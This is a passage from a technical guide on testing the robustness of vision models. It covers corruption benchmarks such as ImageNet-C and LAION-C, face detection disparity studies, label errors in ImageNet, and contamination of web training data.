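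Scoring mistakes are just as common. AlexNet's published errors apply only to ImageNet-C's own images, so anyone who corrupts a different collection has to run AlexNet on it before calculating an mCE. Some papers write the same mCE as 0.77 and others as 77. A tester who uses only 1,000 photographs to save money still has 75,000 altered images, but they are not independent tests. A model that can't recognise the chair in one photograph will probably fail on most of its 75 altered versions, so the margin of error depends mainly on the number of photographs.

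Corruptions that move parts of an image need extra care when the test involves locations. Elastic transformation doesn't change whether a label is correct, but it shifts parts of the picture while the boxes around objects stay where they were. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector can then lose points for putting its box in the right place.

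## Running and scoring a face detection test

A tester can apply the same corruptions to photographs of people and see which faces a detector no longer finds. Scoring the result is harder than for labelling, because a detector can return too few boxes, too many, or boxes that are slightly out of place. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, ran more than five million images through six detectors, but someone running a much smaller test would face most of the same choices. They tested the commercial services in mid-2021, so their scores don't show how those companies' current products perform.

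### Design and cost

Dooley and colleagues tested the face detection services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three academic detectors with public code (MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face) that had scored highly on WIDER FACE. They took 66,662 photographs from Adience, UTKFace, Casual Conversations and Open Images MIAP. They included at most 1,500 photographs of people with any one combination of characteristics, such as women aged 25 to 35, so that the most common groups would not dominate the results. They made 75 altered copies of each photograph, as in ImageNet-C, for a total of 5,066,312 images including the originals.

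The study's reported cost was $17,507.55. Google charged about $7,230, Amazon and Microsoft charged about $4,270 each, and the rest went on storage, computing and tax. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) reports the same total for an earlier version of the study that covered only the commercial services, so the figure probably leaves out the academic detectors.

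Most testers could spend far less by giving each image only one corruption at one severity, in rotation, as in a benchmark described by Becker and colleagues. For the same photographs, this design needs two images per photograph instead of 76, which would cut the three companies' fees from about $15,800 to about $415. Each combination of corruption and severity would still have about 889 photographs, enough for a margin of error of ±2 percentage points if the detector finds 90% of the faces, but too few to compare small groups of people on a single corruption.

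### The clean output as the truth

Dooley and colleagues had no human-drawn face boxes for any of the four collections, so they treated each system's output on the clean image as correct and measured how far its output on the altered copies differed from it.

Suppose a collection has 100 faces. One system finds 80 of them in the clean images and the same 80 after an algorithm has added noise, so it gets a perfect score. Another finds all 100 in the clean images but only 90 in the noisy ones, so it scores about 0.9. The second system ranks lower even though it finds ten more faces in the noisy images.

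The researchers chose this rule to separate the effect of the noise from how good each system was to begin with. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, January 2022) adds that human boxes would introduce other sources of difference. It doesn't list any, but an obvious candidate is the way each system draws its boxes. If a human box runs from forehead to chin and measures 100 by 100 pixels, and a service includes the hair and returns 100 by 130, the intersection over union (IoU) is only 0.77, even on a clear picture. Comparing the service with itself removes that problem.

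Scoring a detector against its own output on clean images seems a reasonable way to measure how much noise changes that output. An operator can't use the score to tell how many faces the system will miss, because it leaves out the faces missed on the clean images, which are likely to be the difficult ones. The score can also reverse a comparison between groups of people. For example, a detector might find 95 of 100 younger people on clean images and 85 after noise is added, but only 70 of 100 older people on clean images and 65 after noise. It keeps 89% of the younger faces it found on clean images and 93% of the older ones, yet it finds 85% of all the younger people present and only 65% of the older people.

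How much this matters depends on how many faces a system misses on clean images. The 2021 version of the study reports error rates well under 1% for the commercial services on clean images. That is believable for Adience and UTKFace, where every picture is a crop around one face, but much harder to establish for the whole scenes in MIAP. Error rates can be far higher with other detectors and collections. *FairDeFace* (2025), a study of tools that disguise faces, ran five open-source detectors on several collections of unaltered face photographs. On the BFW collection, RetinaFace found 28% of the faces and SSD almost none, although both found nearly all the faces in the other collections. The paper attributes this to BFW's image quality, but a failure that extreme might also come from the set-up, such as the size of the input images. Either way, a test that took RetinaFace's clean output as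 the truth would leave out almost three-quarters of the faces in BFW.

Drawing boxes by hand takes relatively little work because a box drawn on the clean image also fits every altered copy, unless the corruption moves parts of the picture. Boxes drawn on 1,000 photographs could also be used to score 75,000 altered copies.

The 2021 study did this on a small scale. Its main score was cruder than the later one. It counted an error whenever the number of faces detected in the altered image differed from the number in the clean one, so losing one real face and gaining one false one counted as no error. To check this score, Dooley and colleagues drew boxes on 772 randomly chosen images and calculated precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The two measures had a correlation of 0.91, which is good support for using face counts as a simpler substitute, at least on collections where most pictures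 show one person. A tester with a limited budget could score several hundred photographs against human-drawn boxes and the rest against the clean output, and report both results.

### When the box moves but the face is found

In their 2022 paper, Dooley and colleagues replaced the face count with average precision (AP), averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Like average recall on FHIBE, this score falls when the boxes fit the faces less closely. The table shows what happens to a box 100 pixels square in a picture with one face.

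| Change in the box | IoU | Thresholds passed | Score for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 2 pixels sideways | 0.961 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| Moves 5 pixels sideways | 0.905 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| Moves 10 pixels sideways | 0.818 | 7 of 10 | 0.7 |
| Moves 10 pixels sideways and 10 down | 0.681 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Grows by 10 pixels on every side | 0.694 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Disappears | 0 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

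A detector that finds all 100 faces in a set but shifts every box by 10 pixels scores 0.7, about the same as one that misses 30 faces and places the other 70 boxes exactly. If the boxes are used to blur faces for privacy, the shift would usually be harmless, but missing 30 faces would be a serious failure.

This effect probably influenced the study's results. On UTKFace, four of the six systems did worst under elastic transformation, where a detector can lose marks for following a face to its new position. In 2021, when the same researchers only counted faces, they named noise, zoom blur and weather as the most harmful corruptions, but not elastic transformation.

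It is better to report missed people and misplaced boxes separately. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) does this when testing software that looks for missing people in drone photographs. It counts a person as found if the predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a human-drawn box. Then, only for people found in both the clean and the altered image, it measures the overlap between the two predicted boxes and how far the centre moved relative to the box's size. In this test, the boxes for people found in both images mostly stayed on the person, so nearly all the damage came from people the detectors no longer found.

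### Overall results from 2021

The 2022 paper charts overall AP on a scale marked from 0.5 to 0.8 and concludes that face detectors sometimes perform badly on noisy images. As a group, the three commercial services did better than the academic detectors on every collection, though no service was consistently the best. One academic detector, MogFace, beat all three services on UTKFace.

For most of the same tests, the paper from January 2022 gives the precision on each altered image, averaged over all images, again treating the output on the clean image as correct. These figures are not comparable with AP scores. Where the paper gives only a range for several systems, or places them between two others, the table does the same.

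| System | Adience (%) | UTKFace (%) | MIAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MogFace | 92.8 | 92.3 | 70–77 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 82–92 | 82–86 |
| Google Cloud | 86.2 | 82–92 | 82–86 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 82.5 | 82–92 | 82–86 |
| YOLO5Face | 71.7 | 81.7 | 70–77 |
| TinaFace | 54.9 | 63.5 | 70–77 |

MogFace leads on cropped portraits but trails all three services on whole scenes, so a buyer who had tested only on Adience would have picked the wrong system for a street camera. The MIAP figures probably overstate every system's performance, because precision ignores missed faces. A detector that finds ten faces in the clean image and only one in the noisy copy still gets a perfect score.

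The most damaging corruption depended more on the collection than on the detector:

| Collection | Most damaging | Least damaging |
|---|---|---|
| Adience | A type of noise for five systems, snow for Google | Brightness for five systems, pixelation for Google |
| Casual Conversations | Zoom blur for all six | Frosted glass blur for all six |
| MIAP | Zoom blur for all six | Brightness for four systems |
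| UTKFace | Elastic transformation for four systems, noise for two | Brightness for five systems |

Dooley and colleagues don't explain the pattern, but the position and size of the faces may account for part of it. Zoom blur blends the picture with enlarged copies of itself. This smears anything near the edge but hardly disturbs the centre, where the faces are in Adience and UTKFace. Frosted glass blur moves pixels only a short distance, so it does little to a face that fills much of a large video frame. If so, "severity 3" is a different test on each collection. Vinaykumar and Kamasani had the same difficulty when they scaled their motion blur to the size of the picture. The blur was 100 pixels long in one collection and 16 in the other, although most of the people were in the same range of sizes in both. Testers should therefore state the strength of a blur relative to the height of the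 faces.

In the 2021 study, Google's service handled noise better than its two competitors, and Dooley and colleagues suspect that Google was cleaning up images before analysing them. In the 2017 Cloud Vision experiment, Hosseini and colleagues had shown that a noise filter restores most of the lost answers. Google may have adopted something similar, but neither team could inspect the service's internal workings.

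### Differences between groups of people

To compare groups, Dooley and colleagues used odds ratios. If a system gives a certain result with probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio for groups A and B is

OR = [ p_A / (1 − p_A) ] / [ p_B / (1 − p_B) ].

A ratio of 1 means no difference. When errors are rare, the ratio is close to one error rate divided by the other, so 1.10 means roughly 10% more errors.

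The 2022 paper shows its odds ratios only in a plot, but the 2021 version gives error rates for the three commercial services combined. An error here is a change in the number of faces found. The last column is calculated from these rates using the formula above.

| Comparison | Collection | Error rates (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | Adience | 19.8 and 18.8 | 1.07 |
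| Masculine and feminine | Casual Conversations | 9.6 and 8.9 | 1.09 |
| Masculine and feminine | MIAP | 15.4 and 13.7 | 1.15 |
| Masculine and feminine | UTKFace | About 9.0 for both | 1.0 |
| Darker and lighter skin | Casual Conversations | 9.7 and 8.5 | 1.16 |
| Dim and bright light | Casual Conversations | 12.5 and 7.8 | 1.69 |

Lighting made much more difference than gender or skin type, and age could matter even more. In the January 2022 paper, the odds ratios comparing the oldest group with middle-aged people were between 1.10 and 1.66 for the academic detectors on Adience and UTKFace. On MIAP the ratio was 1.10 for TinaFace, 2.85 for MogFace and 3.34 for YOLO5Face. At a ratio of 3.34, a detector that gets full marks on 90% of the pictures of middle-aged people would get full marks on only 73% of the pictures of older people. When scored by AP, the detectors again did worse on the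 oldest group than on middle-aged people in every comparison.

Across six systems and four collections, noise did more harm to masculine-presenting people in 19 of the 24 comparisons, to feminine-presenting people in four, and equally to both in one. This was unexpected, because earlier audits of face analysis had mostly found higher errors for women. Dooley and colleagues suggest that hair makes a feminine-presenting person's head take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this. The later finding on FHIBE that RetinaFace has trouble with people without visible hair is loosely consistent with their explanation. The 24 comparisons are not independent evidence, since all six systems were tested on the same four collections, and the differences were small in most of them.

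All six systems did worse on darker skin. In dim light, the paper's significance tests still found a difference between skin types for Google, TinaFace and YOLO5Face, but not for Amazon, Microsoft and MogFace, so they only partly support its claim that the gap shrinks to zero. A smaller gap in dim light isn't reassuring, because errors rise for everyone.

Both 2022 papers also compare bias in the commercial services and the academic detectors. The January paper concludes that the academic detectors showed less bias, but the later one finds no systematic difference. Between the two papers, the researchers changed the score and added Casual Conversations, which they had left out in January because its licence might forbid altering the images. The conclusion changed after these revisions, so it is a poor basis for choosing a supplier.

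### Choosing a confidence threshold

AP covers all confidence thresholds at once, but a system in use has only one. Vinaykumar and Kamasani choose it on clean validation images and then keep it fixed for every altered image. They pick the threshold with the highest F1, a score that balances missed and false detections:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false detections + misses).

Suppose the validation images contain 1,000 faces. At a threshold of 0.3 the detector finds 940 faces and reports 160 false ones, so F1 is 0.90. At 0.5 it finds 910 with 50 false ones (0.93), and at 0.7 it finds 820 with 10 false ones (0.90). The tester would choose 0.5. Lowering the threshold for the foggy images would probably recover some faces, but the result would then apply to a system that someone retunes whenever the weather changes.

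F1 gives missed faces and false detections equal weight, which suits few operators. Software that blurs faces before publication should rarely miss one, but can tolerate blurring some objects that aren't faces. A more practical rule is to decide how many false detections are acceptable and use the lowest threshold that stays within that limit.

A fixed confidence threshold can exaggerate a failure if noise lowers the detector's confidence without hiding the face. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore also report average precision (AP), which doesn't depend on a single threshold. In their test, an exposure that kept only 4.5% of the light reduced recall to exactly zero for three detectors on two collections. AP collapsed too, so a different threshold would not have prevented the failure.

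When testing a commercial service, the tester should also record the model and settings used. Microsoft offered three face detection models in 2021, and Dooley and colleagues chose the newest, which Microsoft described as the best on small, turned and blurry faces. A customer still using an older model might have had different results.

### Counting false detections

Precision is an awkward measure of false detections because it depends on how many faces the pictures contain. A detector that misses no faces and reports one false face per 100 images has a precision of 99.9% on photographs with 12 faces each, about the average in WIDER FACE. On images from a corridor camera, with one face in every 100, its precision is 50%, although it reports false faces at the same rate.

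A count of false detections per image, or per hour, is easier to interpret. A camera that sends five images a second produces 18,000 an hour, so one false face per 1,000 images means 18 false alarms an hour. Measuring this rate requires images without faces, which none of the collections in the 2022 study provides as a separate set. If a detector reports nothing in 3,000 such images, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n for n images). The images should come from different cameras and times of day, because 3,000 consecutive frames of one corridor provide little more information than a single frame.

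Treating a system's output on the clean image as the truth makes the score less reliable. If the system mistakes a clock for a face in both the clean and noisy images, the mistake counts as a success. If noise stops the mistake, the system loses points.

### Reporting groups with honest intervals

A tester can calculate recall separately for each group if they match faces one by one and know who is in each box. False detections belong to no group, so they are better reported by camera or type of scene.

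The intervals need more care than the number of images suggests. Casual Conversations has about 15 videos of each person, and the 75 altered copies of a frame are anything but independent. If each person appears in m photographs and the results for one person have a correlation of ρ, then n photographs are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,500 photographs of 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 290. At 90% recall, the margin of error grows from ±1.5 to ±3.5 percentage points.

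The 2022 study does not seem to account for this. One of its groups, people over 65 with darker skin whose gender was recorded as "other", has only 15 photographs, which could all show the same person. Yet the significance tests for Amazon's service give p-values that round to zero when comparing this group with each of the 16 others. Such p-values would be very hard to get from 15 independent photographs, which suggests that the tests treated the altered copies as separate observations. The broad findings on age and lighting are probably safe, since the effects are large and appear in nearly every system, but small differences reported as significant are more doubtful.

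Resampling gives better intervals. The tester draws people at random from the collection, allowing repeats, until the sample has as many people as the original. For each person drawn, the sample includes all their photographs and altered copies. The tester recalculates the gap between the groups, repeats the process 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. Vinaykumar and Kamasani resample images instead of people, which works only if each person appears in just one image.

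People without a label should have their own row in the results. On MIAP, the commercial services' error rate was 19.3% for people whose gender the annotators recorded as unknown, higher than for either labelled group. Many of these faces may be small or partly hidden, and the category also includes all children. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) shows how much excluding unlabelled people can change a score. It tested YOLO11, a general-purpose detector, on finding whole people in unaltered photographs, and found average recall of about 0.82 to 0.83 across demographic groups. On one collection, about 10% of the images had no skin tone label. The analysis by skin tone excluded those images, and its recall was about three points higher than in the analysis by gender, a larger difference than the gap between the groups.

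### Tests since 2021

The commercial results badly need repeating, but recent audits don't necessarily cover detection. For example, *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Ferreira and Valença, 2026) examines how Amazon Rekognition, Google's Vision AI and the Chinese service Face++ assign a gender to a face.

Newer detectors also lose accuracy on corrupted images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four general-purpose detectors, including YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, on everyday scenes with a mixture of corruptions. All four lost accuracy steadily as severity rose, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and when averaged over the stricter thresholds, so looser boxes can't fully explain the loss. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that the damage varies greatly with the type of corruption. On one of their collections, the detectors that found nobody in low light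 lost at most 11% of their recall in simulated rain. Simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast by nearly the same amount, yet YOLOv11 found 39% of the people through the smoke and 6% through the dust.

These detectors were tested on people or everyday objects, so their scores don't apply to faces, but the same procedure can be used for face detection and needs little hardware. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran 168 combinations of three detectors with different image collections and conditions on a single consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and published the code for others to use on their own systems.

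## Checking the labels and whether the model has seen the images

A test score can be misleading even when the tester runs every step correctly. Some of the labels may be wrong, so that right answers count as errors. The model may also have trained on the test images, or on many others like them, so that the score overstates how well it will do on new ones. Both problems affect ImageNet and the collections derived from it. They matter more as models improve, because a strong model makes few real errors and faulty labels account for a larger share of the errors counted against it.

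### How many of ImageNet's labels are wrong

ImageNet labels each photograph only with the object that someone had searched for. One picture is labelled only "computer mouse" but also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a sweatshirt, so a model that answers "desk" gets no credit.

Several teams have since relabelled some or all of the 50,000 validation images. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators looked at ten images from each category and chose every label that applied from a short list of candidates. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) covers the whole set. To produce its labels, known as ReaL, people accepted or rejected labels from a group of models, so an object that none of the models had labelled could easily go unrecorded. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), paid workers reviewed labels that an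 algorithm had flagged as suspicious.

The latest corrections date from 2026. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 625 categories in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, leaving out most of the wildlife that only experts can tell apart. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues then covered all 1,000 in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. To make the new labels, called ReImageNet, seven trained annotators used suggestions from models and drew boxes around the objects that a viewer notices straight away.

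| Relabelling | Images | Original label wrong | Several valid objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten images per category (2020) | 10,000 | – | 21.6% |
| ReaL (2020) | 50,000 | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| Flagged labels (2021) | Suspicious images only | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 625 categories (2026) | 31,250 | 13.8% | 37.9% |
| ReImageNet (2026) | 50,000 | About 12% | 33.3% |

The shares depend heavily on what the annotators had to do. Volkov and colleagues at first asked theirs to label everything visible, and they think this explains their high share of images with several objects. The 5.8% figure, which *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) quotes, covers only errors that workers confirmed after an algorithm had flagged them, so the true rate is probably higher. (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* gives the same study's estimate as about 20%.)

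Guo (2026) found in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that the two full relabellings, ReaL and ReImageNet, agree on whether the original label is correct for only 86% of images. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Others are very hard to confirm. A snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was actually an American sidewinder, which looks almost identical, and the annotators confirmed this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

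The new labels contain mistakes too. When Kisel and colleagues showed annotators the images where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases. The evidence seems to support an error rate of 11% to 16%, and nobody can currently give a much more precise estimate.

### Comparing strong models on corrected labels

One percentage point on the validation set is 500 images, and about 6,000 of the original labels are wrong. Suppose model A matches the original label on 44,000 images (88%) and model B on 43,500 (87%). On the 6,000 images with wrong labels, A gives the same wrong label 2,400 times and B 1,700 times. That leaves A with 41,600 correct answers on the properly labelled images and B with 41,800, so B is slightly better at naming what is in the picture despite its lower score.

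A model can learn such mistakes in training, because ImageNet's training images went through the same labelling process. EVA-02, a classifier fine-tuned on those images, scored 19 points higher than the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 against the original labels. But on images where ReImageNet's annotators found a single object that didn't match the original label, EVA-02 was right 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%.

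Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on both sets of labels, leaving out images with no object from any ImageNet category. Eight of the models are shown here.

| Model | Original labels (%) | Corrected labels (%) | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 1, 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 2, 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 3, 5 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 86.7 | 89.0 | 4, 3 |
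| DINOv3 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 5, 7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 6, 4 |
| SigLIP | 84.9 | 87.9 | 7, 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 8, 8 |

DINOv3 leads SigLIP by 1.6 points on the original labels but trails it by 0.2 on the corrected ones. A larger test set would not have prevented this reversal, since the usual margin of error only covers chance in the choice of images. The top two models still keep their places, and GPT-5.4 stays well behind. *Pervasive Label Errors* similarly found that removing the faulty images left the top five of 34 models unchanged, although the order changed drastically on the faulty images alone.

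*DINOv3* (2025) reports a similar case using a different method, which trains a simple classifier on ImageNet for each model. On the original validation labels, DINOv3 scored 88.4%, SigLIP 2 89.1% and a model called PEcore 89.3%. On the ReaL labels, DINOv3 and PEcore both scored 90.4%, and SigLIP 2 scored 90.5%. PEcore's 0.9-point lead over DINOv3 on the original labels was therefore little reason to choose it.

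A model's overall score can also stay almost the same when the labels are corrected, even if many of its individual answers are marked differently. In Kisel and colleagues' test, EVA-02 scored 90.1% on the old labels and 90.0% on the new ones, but only 84.4% of the images counted as correct under both, so the marks changed for about 11% of the images.

Corrected scores need some care because they usually give a model credit for naming any valid object in the picture, which raises nearly every model's accuracy. Kisel and colleagues also count every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images that show no ImageNet category. This rule probably accounts for some of the narrowing they report between the best multimodal language model and the best conventional classifier, from 13.7 points to 7.7. Volkov and colleagues leave those images out, and the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 still shrinks from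 18.8 points to 13.7, so the narrowing seems to be real.

For a close comparison between two models, a tester could use only the images on which the original label, ReaL and ReImageNet all agree on a single object. This also removes many cluttered scenes, so the tester should report the result alongside the full score. The same list of images works for ImageNet-C, which reuses the validation photographs.

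### Why collections of hard images attract wrong labels

A wrong label makes a picture look difficult, because good models keep failing on it. Anyone who builds a test from the images that models get wrong will therefore tend to collect labelling errors. If π is the share of wrong labels in the original collection, f the share of all images that survive the selection and c the share of the wrongly labelled ones that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

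θ = πc / f.

Guo measured this with 66 classifiers and the ReImageNet labels. If images are kept only when one ResNet-50 fails on them, a quarter remain, and 28% of those have wrong labels. If all 66 classifiers have to fail, only 1,892 images (3.8%) remain, and 61% of those with a clear verdict on their labels have wrong ones. With π at 11.1%, the formula gives a c of about 21%, which means that about one in five wrongly labelled images passes the strictest selection, compared with fewer than one in 50 correctly labelled ones.

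Many of the remaining survivors show several objects. Someone building a hard test would want correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything that was there. Only 11% of the survivors meet that description.

This affects published benchmarks to very different degrees. ImageNet-Hard keeps images that CLIP got wrong in all of 324 zoomed crops, and half of its images come from ImageNet. Guo found that 32% of those ImageNet images he could match and check have no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A has a much lower error rate. One annotator, who did not see any model's answers, could decide on 140 of its images and found 10% of them mislabelled (range 5% to 16%), about the same as in ImageNet itself. Hendrycks and colleagues picked clear images by hand after the automatic filter, which probably reduced the errors.

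Scores can also depend on how leniently corrected labels are applied. In Guo's rescoring of ImageNet-Hard, the best model gained 8.0 points when either the old or the new labels counted as correct, but only 1.0 point when the new labels replaced the old ones. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places when only the new labels counted.

Volkov and colleagues estimate at least 2,861 wrong labels in ImageNet-Sketch, 436 in ImageNetV2 and 456 in ImageNet-R. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer, counted how often that answer contradicted the label, and subtracted the rate at which the two models are jointly wrong on ImageNet. This assumes that the models share mistakes equally often on every collection. They may well share more mistakes on sketches than on photographs, so the figures, which the paper calls lower bounds, look more like rough estimates.

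A tester with little time should at least look at the images that every model got wrong. If most of them are mislabelled, the failures on these images mostly reflect labelling errors rather than weaknesses in the models.

### Near copies and similar styles in web training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test images, near copies of them, or the kind of perturbation that the test applies. It has long existed on a small scale, and ImageNet's training set contains near copies of 2.67% of its validation images. The problem is larger for models trained on web images, because test collections such as ImageNet-Sketch also came from the web.

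*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested how much CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, had benefited from training on images similar to the test images. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, contains near copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP trained on LAION-400M correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches with a duplicate in the training data, and 35% of those with no similar image there.

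That difference doesn't prove that the copies caused the success, since popular subjects may be easier. The researchers therefore retrained CLIP from scratch on pruned data. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar to the test image. The remaining web data was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

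The researchers removed 8.3 million of about 200 million training images because they closely resembled images in ImageNet-Sketch, and CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Similar pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that collection from 72.9% to 69.5%. Pruning made almost no difference to accuracy on four other collections, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same validation accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so the researchers concluded that close similarity between training and test images explains only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

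They acknowledged a gap in the pruning. It deleted a sketch of a dog if the test contained a very similar one, but left sketches of cats and horses, from which a model can still learn how drawings represent objects. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later found that at least 6.4% of the pruned data still consisted of drawings, paintings and similar renditions.

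This time they labelled images by hand, trained a program on them to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to collect 57 million LAION pictures that were almost certainly photographs. CLIP trained on these scored 17.8% on test renditions, compared with 39.6% when trained on 57 million random LAION pictures. The photograph-only model wasn't worse in general, since it scored slightly higher on test photographs, at 39.7% against 37.0%.

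The filter had also removed many ambiguous pictures, which might have caused some of the drop. But when the researchers replaced 13 million photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%, which makes the lack of renditions by far the most likely cause. The effect was stable from 4 million to 57 million training images. It is reasonable to expect the same effect in models trained on billions of images, but this is an extrapolation.

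The later experiment overturns much of the earlier conclusion. A high ImageNet-R score from a model trained on web images is mostly evidence that it was trained on many drawings. A search for copies of the test images would not have revealed this.

### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about corruptions in *LAION-C*. Blur, noise and heavy compression are so common on the web that Li and colleagues easily found images like ImageNet-C's in LAION by searching for the names of the corruptions. A model trained on web images may do well on ImageNet-C because it can handle unexpected damage, or because it has seen these kinds of damage many times in training.

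ImageNet-C also leaves little room for further improvement. *DINOv3* reports an error score of 19.6 on it, compared with 24.1 for the model's predecessor. If this is the standard mCE, the comparable score for ResNet-50 is 76.7. A system that always named an object in the picture correctly would still get an mCE of about 15, because roughly 12% of the labels are wrong and mCE is measured relative to AlexNet's error, which averages 79%. Further gains near that level may come more from learning ImageNet's labelling habits than from greater robustness.

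LAION-C replaces the familiar corruptions with six artificial distortions:

- Mosaic cuts the picture into tiles and replaces each with another image of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates the colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.
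- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, despite the name. Li and colleagues grouped 285 of ImageNet's categories into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool, and chose 273 images for each class. They removed by hand any picture that showed objects from two classes, which avoids most of the labelling problems described above. Applying six distortions at five strengths to each image produces 131,040 images.

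They offer three kinds of evidence that these images are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. One is the search for examples. Another is difficulty, since models that all do well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C spread out widely on LAION-C. The third is a measure called the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network, in this case a version of CLIP, turns each image into a list of numbers describing its features, and the FID compares two collections by the averages μ and covariances Σ of those numbers:

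FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ).

The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, where 0 means the collections are identical. This supports the argument, but a distance between whole collections also depends on what the photographs show, and LAION-C covers a narrower range of subjects.

Difficulty alone would be weak evidence, because a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys the picture. To check this, Li and colleagues trained one large model on more than 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%. On the strongest vertical lines it rose from 19% to 90%, so even those images had kept enough information to be labelled. The average gain of about 30 points is also a rough measure of how much familiarity with a distortion can raise accuracy, and therefore of how far contamination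 could inflate a score.

### How people and models compare on LAION-C

The researchers tested 58 models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample. In a darkened laboratory, 19 students each classified 600 distorted images, for a total of 11,400 trials. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Guessing would score about 6%. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths of distortion, and the best model varies by row.

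| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best listed model (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 28.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 18.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 23.4 |

The best models roughly match the best people on the first three distortions and easily beat them on the other three. A few years earlier, people were far ahead on similar tests. The top model overall, a version of EVA, averaged 67.5%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

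The comparison somewhat favours the models. Each student seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" in each row is the best of about six people, while the best model is chosen from a much larger number. People might also do better with more than 2.5 seconds. These differences could change the close results, but could hardly change the lead of 35 to 40 points on the luminance checkerboard and geometric shapes.

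Models and people also fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and p_e is how often that would happen by chance. If two observers are each right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 68%, and an actual agreement of 78% gives a κ of 0.31. Values between models and people were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45. When stickers cover nearly the whole object, some models apparently use what is left of the background. That works if boats appear on water, and an operator whose objects turn up in unusual places shouldn't count on it.

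### Unfamiliar distortions and ordinary blur

LAION-C can be criticised for using distortions that no camera produces, such as mosaics of other photographs. Li and colleagues accept that the distortions are highly artificial, but say this is necessary because web-trained models have probably seen every realistic kind of damage. They describe the benchmark as a proxy for unseen challenges.

The objection is right when the test is used to judge a system for a particular deployment. An operator can't use a LAION-C score to estimate how often a camera with a dirty lens will cause errors, and it would be a mistake to reject a system for a warehouse because it performs badly on mosaics. It seems plausible that models that handle mosaics well also cope better with real faults that nobody anticipated, but the benchmark provides no evidence for this.

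However, LAION-C's rankings differ from ImageNet-C's. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two benchmarks was 0.66, so about one pair of models in six changes order. LAION-C is measuring something that ImageNet-C misses, though its practical value is not yet clear.

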